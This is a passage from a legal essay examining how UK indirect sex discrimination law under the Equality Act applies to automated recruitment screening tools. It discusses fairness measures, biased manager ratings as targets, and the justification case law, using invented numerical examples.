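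Lady Hale replied that an employer can still defeat a claim by someone who failed for reasons particular to her, such as not preparing. The employer can also argue under section 23 that her circumstances were materially different from those of a candidate who did everything asked of him, and can still justify the test. With a screening tool, the first defence would cover an applicant who left half the form blank or had no driving licence.

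The position is less clear for a woman who applied properly but scored 35 when the cut-off was 70. Lady Hale's examples all concern a candidate's own conduct, not lack of ability. If the claimant challenges a deduction for career gaps, however, an employer using a model can score her application again without the deduction, a test that the Home Office could not run. If she still gets only 45, the deduction did not cause her rejection. If she challenges the tool as a whole, there is no single feature to remove, so the employer would have to show that a version without the disparity would also have rejected her. That is much harder to show, and a low score from the disputed tool should not be enough by itself.

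### How the usual fairness measures relate to section 19

Computer scientists have proposed many measures of whether a model is fair, and vendors often report one of them. To compare these measures, suppose that 300 of the 1,000 women and 300 of the 1,000 men in the invented example would do the job well, and that the tool puts through 78 of these women and 120 of these men.

| What is compared | Women | Men | Measure that requires equality |
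|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants put through | 13% | 20% | Statistical parity |
| Good performers among those put through | 60% | 60% | Predictive parity |
| Good performers who get through | 26% | 40% | Equal opportunity |
| Other applicants who get through | 7.4% | 11.4% | Equalised odds, together with equal opportunity |
| All decisions that are correct | 72.6% | 74% | Equal accuracy |

A screening tool could give a woman who would do the job well a 26% chance of being recommended, compared with 40% for an equally good man. Its vendor could still truthfully advertise that the tool is right about 60% of the women and 60% of the men it recommends, and that its overall accuracy is almost the same for both. The 60% figures leave out everyone the tool rejected, so they don't measure the difference in good applicants' chances.

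Statistical parity is closest to the section 19 comparison between the PCP's effects on women and men in the pool. Sargeant and Magnusson define it in terms of average scores, but a tribunal should look at selection rates. Women and men can have the same average score while a larger share of the men are above the cut-off, if men's scores are more spread out.

Equal opportunity compares like with like, so it may seem to fit section 23 better, but someone first has to define a good applicant. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026), a study of bias monitoring conducted with a large European recruitment platform, found that the industry needed transparent criteria for who counts as qualified before it could use this measure. Even with a definition, an employer will not know how the rejected applicants would have performed. It can check the 60%, at least for the people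 it hires, but not the 26% or the 40%, so the measure that is easiest to calculate does not show the disadvantage.

A related measure, conditional statistical parity, requires equal results for women and men who have the same legitimate features. Its weakness is the choice of those features. An employer that counts an unbroken career as legitimate makes the mistake of building the disputed condition into the pool. It then compares women without gaps with men without gaps, and the comparison no longer shows any disadvantage from the deduction.

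The measures are linked by simple arithmetic. In each group,

selection rate × share of those selected who are good = share of applicants who are good × share of good applicants selected.

Both sides of the equation equal 0.078 for women (0.13 × 0.60 and 0.30 × 0.26) and 0.12 for men. The same proportion of women and men would do well, and the tool is right about the same proportion of the women and men it selects. Since it selects a smaller proportion of women, it must therefore miss a larger proportion of the women who would do well than of the men who would.

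That changes if a smaller share of women than men would do the job well. Suppose only 195 of the women would, but the tool still selects 78 of them among the 130 women it puts through. It now selects 40% of the good performers in each group, and 60% of those it selects in each group would do the job well. It satisfies predictive parity and equal opportunity, yet the selection rates are still 13% for women and 20% for men. Under *Essop* this is still a particular disadvantage, because the reason for the gap does not matter at this stage. The employer can rely on the difference in performance between the groups when it tries to justify the tool.

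Sargeant and Magnusson criticise computer scientists for treating unequal outcomes as unlawful discrimination, and propose their own measure, conditional estimation parity, which is more relevant to justification. He et al. make a similar point about EU law. A court may find that a system discriminates even though it passes a fairness measure, or may accept a disadvantage that the employer can justify. Failing a fairness measure is therefore a useful warning, but the result does not decide a claim either way.

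### Small pools and missing records

Suppose a vacancy attracts only 12 women and 15 men, and the tool selects two women and five men. The women's selection rate is half the men's, which clearly fails the four-fifths rule. But if the employer had chosen seven candidates at random, women would have received two places or fewer about 30% of the time. According to He and colleagues, companies want advice on the minimum number of candidates they need before they can draw conclusions.

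Combining vacancies gives larger numbers, but adding up the totals can create a false gap, as with the clerical and engineering jobs. It is better to compare women and men within each vacancy and then combine the differences. The Mantel–Haenszel test has been a standard way to do this since 1959. It works only if the employer used the same PCP for every vacancy, and opposite effects in different jobs can still cancel out.

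Some employers do not know which applicants were women. Guessing from first names tends to hide a gap, and asking applicants can also mislead, because those who answer may differ from those who do not. If 90% of successful applicants in the invented example answer an optional question about their sex, but only 40% of rejected men and 30% of rejected women do, the records will contain 117 successful and 261 unsuccessful women, and 180 successful and 320 unsuccessful men. The apparent selection rates are then 31% for women and 36% for men, a ratio of 0.86, so the tool appears to pass the four-fifths rule even though it fails when all applicants are counted.

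"Sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex, following the Supreme Court's ruling in *For Women Scotland*, according to a House of Commons document on the draft revision of the equality code. An employer that asks only about gender identity has therefore recorded something slightly different, though the difference will rarely change the selection rates much.

Sometimes nobody knows who the applicants were, or there were none. When a tool searches a database for people to invite, the pool is everyone it searched, and most of them will never learn that it passed them over. A claimant may then have to use figures for a wider population. Mishcon de Reya says that a pool can be the people living near a workplace or even the whole economically active population, and the US Supreme Court relied on census figures in *Griggs*. Such figures might help to show that fewer women than men have an unbroken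 career, but they cannot show how a model with hundreds of features scores women.

### Older women and other combinations

A tool may disadvantage older women without disadvantaging women or older people in general. In another invented example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and 200 of each are over 50.

| Applicants | Women put through | Men put through | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 10 of 200 (5%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 15% |
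| 50 or under | 140 of 800 (17.5%) | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 15% |
| All | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Comparing candidates by sex alone or by age alone shows no gap, but a woman over 50 is only a fifth as likely to be selected as a man over 50.

Section 14 of the *Equality Act 2010* deals with combined characteristics, but it covers only direct discrimination and was still not in force in April 2026. Section 19 refers to "a relevant protected characteristic", in the singular, and for sex the Act defines people who share the characteristic as people of the same sex. Mr Essop relied on both age and race, but the pass rates in his case compared one characteristic at a time. The first tribunal in *Dobson* refused to treat "being female with caring responsibilities" as a protected characteristic, but Dobson could still rely on her sex alone and treat childcare as the reason women were at a disadvantage.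 In the table, women as a whole are at no disadvantage, so an older woman cannot rely on her sex alone.

The claimant could argue under section 23 that, because comparisons must involve no material difference in circumstances and age affects the tool's results, a tribunal should compare women with men of the same age. Among applicants over 50, the selection rates are 5% for women and 25% for men. The employer would reply that the pool must include everyone because the tool scored everyone, and Lady Hale's insistence in *Naeem* on counting all those affected supports that reply. The claimant's case would be stronger if she could identify a PCP that applied only to older applicants, such as a deduction for qualifications more than 25 years old, because that PCP would limit the pool to those applicants.

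The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to strengthen protection against dual discrimination, as part of a new Race Equality Act. The government announced a draft bill in July 2024 but had not introduced it by 12 May 2026, according to Full Fact's *Gov Tracker* (2026). An employer can already check its selection rates by age and sex together, although each extra division makes the groups smaller, and in this example the finding about older women is based on the ten who got through.

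## Whether accurate prediction is a legitimate aim pursued by suitable means

If a woman proves that a screening tool put her and other women at a particular disadvantage, the employer can still defend the tool as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Its most natural argument is that the tool accurately predicts who will do the job well. Some legal scholars think this argument will usually succeed. Others reply that a tool can accurately predict what is in an employer's records and still be a poor guide to how well people do the job.

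### The four stages of justification

The test comes from *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* (1986), a German pension dispute. Bilka, part of a department-store group, gave part-time staff only limited access to its pension scheme, which affected more women than men. It said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse to work late afternoons and Saturdays. The European Court of Justice left the German courts to decide whether this justified the restriction, but held that the employer's measures had to "correspond to a real need on the part of the undertaking" and be appropriate and necessary for meeting that need.

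The leading British authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012). Mr Homer, a retired detective inspector, gave legal advice to police forces. His employer introduced a new top grade and reserved it for staff with a law degree. He met every other condition, but he was 62 and due to retire at 65, and a part-time degree would have taken at least four years. The Supreme Court held that the requirement put people of his age at a particular disadvantage. It sent the question of justification back because the employment tribunal had treated "appropriate", "necessary" and "proportionate" as interchangeable. Lady Hale's judgment separates four questions:

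1. Does the employer's aim correspond to a real need?
2. Is the PCP a suitable way of achieving that aim?
3. Is it reasonably necessary, or does it go further than the aim requires?
4. Does the importance of the aim outweigh the harm to the disadvantaged group?

Necessity and balance involve comparing the tool with other ways of choosing people. An employer that cannot show a real need and a tool suited to meeting it loses before that comparison.

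Lady Hale also held that the tribunal must do the weighing itself. It is not enough for an employer to show that a reasonable employer might have thought the criterion justified, so a human resources director's sincere belief in a product is very weak evidence of justification.

The tribunal must also match each criterion to the aim it is meant to serve. Mr Homer's employer wanted to recruit and retain good staff, but Lady Hale pointed out that a degree requirement might help to attract new lawyers without helping to keep an experienced adviser who had joined under different rules. When the case returned to the tribunal, it found that the employer had not justified the requirement (Brightmine, 2012).

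A measure can be unsuitable even when its aim is legitimate. Lady Hale's example was a pay scale that rises with age, which does not reward experience if it applies to people whether or not they have any. A screening tool can have a similar flaw. Suppose an employer wants experienced applicants, but its tool does not measure experience because it counts only the years since an applicant's last career break. A woman with twelve years' experience who returned from a break two years ago gets credit for two years, and a man with five unbroken years gets credit for five.

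### Saving money and handling volume

Employers often buy screening tools because they receive more applications than their staff can read. At six minutes each, the 2,000 applications in the invented example would take a recruiter 200 hours. Courts have long held that an employer cannot justify discrimination merely because avoiding it would cost more, so the employer has to describe its aim carefully.

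The Court of Appeal reviewed this rule in *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020), a claim by a 38-year-old probation officer. According to Littleton Chambers' *Justifying austerity not solely a question of cost*, Craig Heskett had expected to reach the top of his pay band in eight or nine years. After the government limited public sector pay, his employer cut annual progression from three points on the scale to one, which meant it would take him 23 years. The change disadvantaged younger staff because more of their older colleagues were already at or near the top.

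Heskett argued unsuccessfully that the employer was only saving money. Lord Justice Underhill said a defence fails if the employer's aim "can fairly be described as no more than a wish to save costs". Otherwise, the tribunal should decide whether the aim as a whole is legitimate. An employer that has to live within its means may have a legitimate aim.

On this approach, an employer that replaced its recruiters with software purely to cut the wage bill would fail at the first stage, and Kelly-Lyth agrees that such an aim is unlikely to be adequate. An employer that wanted to fill posts by a certain date with the recruiters it could afford would probably pass. The two cases may differ mainly in how the employer's lawyers describe the same purchase, but Underhill insists that the description be fair, so a tribunal can look at documents from the time of the purchase.

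Handling volume is also a weak defence because it explains why the employer needed a sift, but not why it used this one. Rejecting applications at random or reading only the first 330 to arrive would reduce 2,000 to 330 just as effectively. If the claimant challenges a deduction for career gaps, the employer has to explain what the deduction contributes, and the number of applications is irrelevant to that. The employer will need a further aim, usually to find the applicants who would do the job best.

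An employer may be able to justify a measure temporarily that it could not justify permanently. The Court of Appeal accepted this in *Heskett*, where the employer was already considering how to change the pay system. An employer that switched on an untested tool during a sudden surge of applications might rely on the same reasoning, but this would be much harder two years later if nobody had yet tested the tool.

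### Why a predictive model might usually pass

The main worry about the law is that a model's predictive aim and accuracy seem enough to justify its use. Hacker (2018), in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the model's predictive task will often provide a legitimate aim, and that an accurate model is a suitable means of pursuing it. He also expected an accurate model to outperform human judgement, which would make it hard for a claimant to point to an equally effective alternative.

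Martínez-Ramil (2022), in *Discriminatory algorithms*, similarly concluded that indirect discrimination by machine learning systems will pass the European Court of Justice's test in most scenarios. He based this on the Court's case law and a case study of whether an automated recruitment tool that discriminates through proxies would pass.

In the invented example, about 30% of all applicants would do the job well, compared with 60% of those the tool puts through. The employer tells the tribunal that it needs good staff and that the tool doubles its chance of finding them. The rejected woman can point to the selection rates of 13% for women and 20% for men, but the employer has already accepted those, and she has no figures of her own about who does the job well. *Why the algorithmic recruiter discriminates* similarly places the main difficulty for indirect discrimination claimants after the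 burden has shifted to the employer, when causation works as a "quasi-defence".

This argument is correct that if 60% of the people selected really would do the job well, compared with 30% of applicants, the tool is suitable for finding good staff and the dispute should move on to necessity and balance. But the invented example assumes the 60% figure, whereas a real employer would have to establish it, usually with only managers' ratings, promotions or past hiring decisions as evidence.

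### Accuracy at predicting the wrong thing

Kelly-Lyth answers Hacker with her example of the suitability score that rewards slow speech, active verbs and certain sports. The employer keeps using the model because high scorers later get good assessments from their managers and are promoted quickly. But if the managers are biased in favour of men, the model accurately predicts only whom biased managers will promote.

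Selmi (2022) makes the same criticism of American law, which Kelly-Lyth regards as similar in substance. He describes a "trust us" defence, in which an employer argues only that its algorithm identifies characteristics correlated with success at work. He doubts that a court would accept this, particularly when biased data may have produced the correlation.

A business needs people who can sell, nurse or keep accounts, and managers' ratings are useful only as evidence that they can. If the employer instead defines its aim as predicting those ratings, a model trained on them is bound to look suitable. A tribunal could avoid this mistake by applying Underhill's approach in *Heskett* and asking for a fair description of what the employer was trying to achieve. Kelly-Lyth suggests that some aims should be rejected outright. If a tool predicts "culture fit", a court could hold that the employer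 is merely keeping its workforce as it is, which is not a legitimate aim.

An outcome can be misleading even when the employer has recorded it accurately. Whether someone stayed in the job for a year, for example, doesn't depend on a manager's opinion. But if women left more often because their supervisors gave them the worst shifts, a model trained to predict who stays would give lower scores to applicants who resemble those women. Keeping staff is a legitimate aim, and the model may serve it, but the employer would be using its own treatment of women as a reason to hire fewer of them.

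### Ratings as a substitute for performance

Another hypothetical example shows how biased ratings can turn a fact that has no bearing on applicants' work into a reason for rejecting them. An employer has records on 1,000 past recruits, 500 women and 500 men. In each group 60% do good work, but managers give good ratings to 60% of the men and only 40% of the women. Career gaps make no difference to anyone's work or rating, but 200 of the women have had one, compared with 50 of the men.

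| Past recruits | Women | Men | Rated good | Doing good work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a career gap | 200 | 50 | 44% | 60% |
| Without a career gap | 300 | 450 | 52% | 60% |

People with career gaps have worse ratings only because most of them are women. If a developer trains a model on career gaps and ratings, without data on sex, the model will score applicants with a gap at 0.44 and everyone else at 0.52. An employer that sets the cut-off at 0.5 will reject everyone with a gap. If new applicants resemble past recruits, the tool will put through 60% of women and 90% of men.

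The tool is not a suitable means of finding good workers, because its scores contain no information about who does good work. The employer's evidence will still look respectable. The scores match the ratings exactly for people with gaps and for people without them, and the difference of 8 percentage points is statistically significant, with a z-score of about 2.2.

Checking the model's accuracy separately for women and men would make matters worse if the employer acted on the result. The average score is 0.488 for women, 40% of whom had good ratings, and 0.512 for men, 60% of whom did. Measured against the ratings, the model scores women too high and men too low, so correcting this "error" would lower women's scores further. Capellà Ricart (2024) proposes that accuracy for each social group, including groups defined by combinations of protected characteristics, should be the starting point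 for deciding whether a system discriminates. This is useful only if the outcome the model predicts, here the ratings, is sound.

A better check is to look at each sex separately, which needs no new data and would take an afternoon if the employer had kept records of recruits' sex. Among the women, 40% had good ratings whether or not they had a career gap, and among the men 60% did, so the gap predicts nothing within either sex. However, this check would miss bias from managers who marked people down for career gaps, because the gap would then predict lower ratings for women and men alike. To detect that bias, the employer would need a measure of the work that did not come from the managers.

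### Separating estimation error from a faulty target

Sargeant and Magnusson provide formulas that distinguish a poor model from a poor target variable. They start with the estimation error, the model's score minus the true probability, which in full for each applicant i is

εᵢ = p̂(yᵢ | xᵢ) − p(yᵢ | xᵢ^true).

Here y is the outcome the employer cares about, such as doing good work, and not a record of it. The model's estimate of the probability of y depends on the information it has, x, while the true probability depends on everything that affects the outcome, x^true. Even someone who knew x^true could not be certain of the outcome. Sargeant and Magnusson argue that the modeller is legally responsible for errors in the estimate but not for this remaining uncertainty.

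Conditional estimation parity, their standard that the average error should not differ by sex among applicants with the same legitimate features, is

E[ε | xₚ, xₗ] = E[ε | xₗ].

E means the average, xₚ is the protected characteristic, and xₗ stands for the legitimate features. The size of any departure is

ω = |E[ε | xₗ, xₚ] − E[ε | xₗ]|.

In the career-gap example, every applicant has a true probability of 0.60, so the average error is 0.488 − 0.60 = −0.112 for women and 0.512 − 0.60 = −0.088 for men. With equal numbers of women and men, the overall average error is −0.100. If the gap is not a legitimate feature and the applicants are otherwise alike, ω is 0.012 for both sexes.

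ω is tiny even though the tool puts through 60% of women and 90% of men, because the formula compares average scores and ignores the cut-off. A tribunal should therefore not treat a small ω as proof that the harm is small.

As with conditional statistical parity, the result also depends on which features count as legitimate. If career gaps count, the error is −0.16 for everyone with a gap and −0.08 for everyone without, so ω is zero and the tool passes. The only dispute in this example is whether career gaps are legitimate, and the formula cannot resolve it.

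Sargeant and Magnusson use another formula for the difference between the true target, y, and the recorded one, which they write as ỹ:

γᵢ = ‖p(ỹᵢ | xᵢ^true) − p(yᵢ | xᵢ^true)‖₂.

The double bars measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities. When the outcome is either good or not good, γ is √2 times the difference between the probability of a good rating and the probability of good work. In the example, γ is √2 × 0.20, or about 0.28, for women and zero for men. If the average γ differs between women and men with the same legitimate features, Sargeant and Magnusson regard the recorded target as inappropriate and possibly discriminatory.

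The formula can miss bias because it measures the size of rating errors but not their direction. Suppose 60% of women and 60% of men did good work, but managers gave good ratings to 50% of the women and 70% of the men. The average γ would be about 0.14 for both groups, so the formula would show no disparity, although the ratings plainly favour men. An employer should keep the sign of the difference between the share rated good and the share who did good work, which is −0.10 for women and +0.10 for men.

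When an employer trains a model on ratings, its total error can be written as a sum:

score − chance of good work = (score − chance of a good rating) + (chance of a good rating − chance of good work).

For women in the career-gap example, this is −0.112 = 0.088 − 0.20. The employer can estimate the 0.088 from its own records but not the 0.20, however many records it has, because they contain ratings and not the quality of the work. More data and a better algorithm reduce only the first part of the error. This is the framework's most useful result for a tribunal, because vendors' accuracy figures usually concern only that part.

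### Whether the employer must explain each feature

Hacker argues that the employer need not explain which factors produced a score, because the legal question is whether the practice is effective. Kelly-Lyth accepts that existing case law may support him, but says the legislation does not require this approach. She suggests that courts could ask employers why the features a model has identified are appropriate for the aim. An employer using her suitability score would then have to explain how playing a certain sport relates to the job.

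The answer may depend on which PCP the claimant challenges. If she challenges a deduction for career gaps, *Homer* requires the employer to justify that deduction, and the tool's overall accuracy is not a defence. If she challenges the tool as a whole, the employer must show that the whole tool is suitable, which it could do without explaining every feature.

Sargeant and Magnusson propose that a feature is not legitimate if it would have no place in a true account of what causes the outcome. Hair length may be correlated with sex, and so with many other things, but it has no plausible effect on whether someone repays a loan. A feature can be legitimate in one setting but not in another. A postcode helps to predict flood damage because it reflects the local terrain, but it should not affect whether a student deserves a university place. A Finnish tribunal took a similar approach to the features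 in a bank's credit scores.

A three-year career gap might matter in a job that depends on current tax rules, but is unlikely to matter in one where a new recruit learns everything in the first month. Such explanations are easy to invent. Almost any employer can say that time away from work makes people rusty, just as Duke Power's vice president could say that aptitude tests would improve the workforce. A tribunal should therefore ask for evidence as well as an explanation. The employer could remove the feature, retrain the model, and see whether it becomes worse at predicting a sound measure of performance, which it would not in the career-gap example.

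One reasonable objection to requiring an explanation for everything is that some features may predict good work for reasons nobody has discovered, and the effect of one feature in a complicated model may depend on dozens of others. *Incomprehensible Discrimination* explores this problem through an invented court judgment about models that predict a legitimate goal but have a disparate impact. If an employer has strong, independent evidence that its tool finds good workers, it seems too strict to call the tool unsuitable merely because nobody can explain all of it. Explanations matter most when the evidence about performance is weak or comes from people who may have been biased.

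### Past inequality and real differences

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell make a more basic objection to accuracy. They criticise fairness measures that a perfect predictor would always satisfy, which they call "bias preserving", because such measures treat the existing state of the world as neutral. In their view, European non-discrimination law is also meant to change society and gradually reduce inequality, so reproducing the present accurately is not enough.

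A model that correctly predicted every rating given by managers would satisfy predictive parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and equal accuracy. In the career-gap example, if the employer put through everyone the model predicted would earn a good rating, it would select 40% of women and 60% of men. The model would fail only statistical parity, so a vendor's report that its product passes the other four tests does not rebut a claim that the target variable is biased.

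The argument is less persuasive when the tool predicts a sound measure of the outcome and the difference between men and women is real. Suppose a job requires fluent German, and a smaller share of the women who apply speak it than of the men. A language test will select a smaller share of the women, perhaps because of unequal opportunities long before they applied. Section 19 still lets the employer justify the test, and a tribunal could hardly call it unsuitable for finding German speakers. A tribunal can use the Act's purpose to help decide what counts as accuracy, but not to remove a defence that Parliament included.

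Hacker's later position is close to this. In slides for a seminar on EU anti-discrimination law, Hacker (2022) distinguishes biased modelling from an unequal distribution of qualities between groups. He marks the justification as failing for biased modelling, which includes incorrect labels in the training data, as in his example of Amazon's tool. He marks it as succeeding where the groups really differ, provided that the data approximate reality. Hacker would therefore also reject the justification in Kelly-Lyth's case of biased promotions. The remaining dispute is over how much an employer has to do to show which kind of case it has.

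The burden of proof should largely settle whether the tool is suitable. Section 19 requires the employer to justify the PCP, and an employer that relies on managers' ratings in effect asserts that they measure good work. If it produces no evidence of this, and women have lower ratings than men, the tribunal has no basis for finding the tool suitable. The claimant should not have to prove that the managers were prejudiced.

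### Evidence a tribunal could require

Von Ungern-Sternberg (2022) argues in *Discriminatory AI and the Law* that the law already requires sound methods of predicting people's qualities, because it requires justification. She leaves the detailed standards to lawyers and computer scientists. British tribunals have no fixed list of standards for screening tools, but the reasoning in *Bilka* and *Homer* supports several.

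The employer should start by describing the work. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, an American proposal, would judge an algorithm's validity by the essential and important functions of the job. This fits the requirement that a measure meet a real need. If a warehouse needs people who pick orders quickly and correctly, a tool that predicts "leadership potential" does not meet that need, even if its predictions are excellent.

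Next, the employer should compare scores with an outcome that does not depend entirely on managers' opinions. A warehouse could use error rates, and an employer of programmers could have samples of their work marked by somebody who doesn't know who wrote them. In the career-gap example, such a marker would find good work from 150 of the 250 recruits with gaps and 450 of the 750 without, which is 60% in each case. These measures need checking too, since error rates may depend on who gets the difficult shifts. But if ratings, error rates and blind marking all support the same conclusion, the employer has a much stronger case than with any one of them alone.

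The evidence should also concern this job and these applicants. Sargeant and Magnusson warn that data may be out of date or come from another country. A vendor's study showing that its product predicts sales performance at twenty American companies is weak evidence that it predicts how well receptionists in Leeds will perform. If the vendor has retrained the model since the study, the employer should be able to show that the results still hold.

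Rejected applicants are a harder problem because, as von Ungern-Sternberg observes, they cannot prove that they would have been good employees. An employer could reduce this problem by advancing a small random sample of low scorers to the next stage. In the original example, 402 of the 1,670 rejected applicants, or 24%, would do the job well. If the employer chose 100 of the rejected applicants at random and gave them the same work test as the applicants the tool had selected, about 24 should do well, compared with 60 in every 100 of those selected. A difference that large would be good evidence that the tool works. If the two groups did equally well, the employer would have no reason to keep using it.

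The employer may need separate evidence for the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 70, and 58% of past recruits who scored between 60 and 69 did good work, compared with 60% of those who scored between 70 and 79. Scores might still be useful over the whole range, but they would barely distinguish people in these two bands. The employer could reply that it had only 330 places at the next stage. That is a real constraint, but it is a better reason for limiting the number of people put through than for choosing them by a difference of two percentage points in predicted performance.

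A tool can be suitable without predicting perfectly if it makes a real contribution to finding good staff, though a small contribution counts for less when the tribunal weighs it against the harm. But an employer could rely very little on a vendor's belief that its untested tool is better than random, a belief the Information Commissioner came across in one audit.

Hacker was writing about models with a predictive task and a measured accuracy. A general-purpose language model that marks CVs out of ten usually has neither, so an employer using one is in a weaker position than Hacker assumes. The employer may have a legitimate aim but no evidence that the marks help to achieve it.

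## Less discriminatory alternatives and the balance of harm against need

An employer that has shown its tool finds good workers still has to satisfy the last two stages of the *Homer* test, necessity and balance. Necessity depends largely on whether another method would serve the employer about as well with less disadvantage to women. A developer can train hundreds of versions of a screening model and check whom each would select, whereas Duke Power would have struggled to find many substitutes for its aptitude tests.

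### The tribunal's own judgment

*Hardys & Hansons Plc v Lax* (2005), a Court of Appeal decision, is the main authority on how closely a tribunal should examine the employer's reasons. Lisa Lax recruited managers and tenants for a company with about 250 pubs. When she returned from maternity leave in 2002, she wanted to share the job or do it part-time, but the company refused. It then merged her post into a larger one, insisted that one person do the new job full-time too, and dismissed her.

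The company's witnesses said that two people could not both know every pub and every candidate, that both would have to attend the same meetings, and that the work varied too much to divide. One said that job sharers would have to be telepathic to work together. The employment tribunal examined each objection and found them overstated. A database could hold most of what one job sharer needed to tell the other, and nurses hand over to colleagues at the end of every shift. The tribunal accepted that job sharing carried a slight risk of putting forward an unsuitable candidate, but another manager would notice at the interview. The company lost even though the tribunal also accepted that a competing brewery had no job share for this role.

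In *Lax*, the company argued on appeal that the tribunal should have asked only whether the company's views fell within the range that a reasonable employer might hold. Lord Justice Pill rejected this. He held that a tribunal must decide for itself whether the employer's choice was reasonably necessary, "upon a fair and detailed analysis of the working practices and business considerations involved", but that the employer need not prove that no other arrangement was possible. An employer therefore cannot defend a screening tool by pointing out that its competitors use the same one, though a claimant must do more than suggest that a better tool could exist.

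The judgment in *Lax* also quotes earlier cases on weighing harm against need. In *Allonby*, the tribunal had accepted a college's reasons for dismissing part-time teachers without asking whether obvious alternatives might have saved the same £13,000 a year. In *Barry v Midland Bank* (1999), Lord Nicholls said that the more serious the effect on women, the more cogent the justification must be.

### The multiple-choice test in *Brookes*

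The closest British precedent for automated screening is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's judgment in *The Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017). Several thousand people applied each year for about 35 places as trainee government lawyers. The service made them all take an online Situational Judgment Test, the first of three tests, with multiple-choice answers that a computer could mark.

Terri Brookes, a law graduate who had worked as a paralegal, has Asperger's syndrome. Before applications opened in 2015, she asked the service for a different test format. Her case was that it should have let her write short answers. The service told her that no alternative was available but that it could allow her more time, although the test had no time limit. She scored 12 out of an apparent maximum of 22. The service set the pass mark at 14 after everyone had finished.

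Her claims included indirect disability discrimination, and both sides agreed that the PCP was the requirement to take and pass the test. The medical evidence on why she had failed was inconclusive. The employment tribunal attributed her failure to her Asperger's because she fitted the profile of people whom both expert witnesses expected to be at a disadvantage, she was clearly capable, and nobody offered another explanation. The appeal tribunal added that she did not have to prove why she failed, because it was enough that the format made passing substantially more difficult for her. This should help applicants when a model has reduced their chances but nobody can say what it would otherwise have decided.

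The tribunal accepted that the service had a legitimate aim in testing whether candidates could make effective decisions. The service argued that the multiple-choice format was inseparable from that ability. It also objected that written answers would be expensive, awkward to organise and dependent on a marker's subjective judgment. The tribunal agreed that running two formats would "not be ideal" and that the answers would be hard to compare. But it decided that the disadvantage to Brookes outweighed these difficulties, and noted that the service had refused her request "on principle rather than on practical grounds". It awarded her £860 and recommended that the service apologise in writing and review its procedures. The appeal tribunal dismissed the service's appeal.

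The defence in *Brookes* failed because there was an alternative to the test, even though that alternative was worse for the employer in several ways. The number of applicants and the consistency of computer marking did not justify the test. However, only a few candidates would have needed written answers, and the employer also had a separate duty to make reasonable adjustments for a disabled applicant, which does not exist for sex. If a tool puts women at a disadvantage, the alternative has to work for every applicant, and marking 2,000 sets of written answers would be a much heavier burden. A woman would have a stronger case if the alternative was also automated.

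### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

In the invented example, the tool is wrong about 534 of the 2,000 applicants. It puts through 132 people who would not do the job well and rejects 402 who would. Another model could make the same number of mistakes about different people, and might reject fewer women as a result. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that helping a disadvantaged group need not make a model's predictions worse, because many different models can perform the same task about equally well. This multiplicity undermines the common assumption that each task has one correct model. A developer makes many choices that have no right answer, such as which features to include, how to handle missing data and how to set up the training, and each choice produces a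 slightly different model. Developers already try many versions to find the most accurate, and the paper points out that they could compare the selection rates of those versions at the same time.

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained about four million small models on three public datasets, repeating the same procedures with different random choices to measure how much the resulting models differed. The gap between groups often varied by about 20% from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. The computing would have cost about $165. These figures may be too optimistic for a real vendor, because commercial developers often have far more data, which makes training more expensive and probably makes the models more alike.

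Only one search for less discriminatory alternatives to a commercial model has been well documented. Upstart, an American lender, let an independent monitor examine its loan approval model. The monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones. It then looked for alternatives by trying every combination of the existing features and adjusting the training settings. According to Black and colleagues, the monitor found several models with a smaller disparity whose performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original's. Upstart replied that the monitor's alternative would reduce accuracy unacceptably. The two sides could not agree on how to decide whether two models perform equally well, and reached an impasse.

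### When the alternative is slightly less accurate

Suppose the vendor in the invented example has an alternative model that would put through 145 women and 185 men. The selection rates would be 14.5% and 18.5%, so the gap would shrink from 7 percentage points to 4. But the share of selected people who would do the job well would fall from 60% to 59%, or from 198 people to about 195. The employer wants to keep the original tool because it is more accurate.

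The employer may be unable to show even that. If it measured the 60% on 330 people, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, and 59% is well inside it. Under the Upstart monitor's reasoning, the two models would be equivalent. But that reasoning disadvantages employers with few records, because their margins are widest. A model that found only 55% would also fall inside the margin, though it would probably miss 16 or 17 more good candidates. A tribunal would do better to weigh the likely loss than to treat every model inside the margin as equal.

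Even if the loss of three good candidates is real, it is small compared with what the tool contributes. The employer would find 99 good candidates by choosing 330 applicants at random. The original tool adds another 99 and the alternative adds 96, which is 97% of the original's benefit. With the alternative, the employer would waste three more interviews. In the version of the example where the employer makes 54 job offers, it would still have 195 good candidates to choose from.

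In return, 15 more women would get through. If the 59% applies equally to women and men, the alternative would select about 86 of the 300 women who would do the job well, up from 78, and about 109 of the 300 such men, down from 120. The suitable men who lose their places could fairly complain, as could the suitable women whom the original tool rejected.

The employer should therefore lose if it could reasonably have obtained the alternative. A drop of one percentage point seems easier to bear than the parallel system of written answers in *Brookes*. Neither *Brookes* nor *Lax* sets a limit on how much accuracy an employer must give up, but there must be one. If the alternative found only 165 good candidates, the employer would forgo a third of the tool's benefit and have a good reason to refuse it.

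The employer might be able to use a lottery instead of another model. In the earlier figures, 300 women and 380 men score at least 60, and the tool's cut-off is 70. Suppose 58% of those who score between 60 and 69 would do the job well. If the employer picked 330 people at random from everyone who scored 60 or more, it would on average put through 146 women and 184 men, and 59% of those selected would do well. The alternative model gives almost exactly the same result. Applicants may dislike lotteries, but an employer that could get this result from one would find it hard to argue that a cut-off of 70 was necessary.

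Even if the employer adopted the alternative, a gap of 4 percentage points may still be a particular disadvantage, and the employer would have to justify that too.

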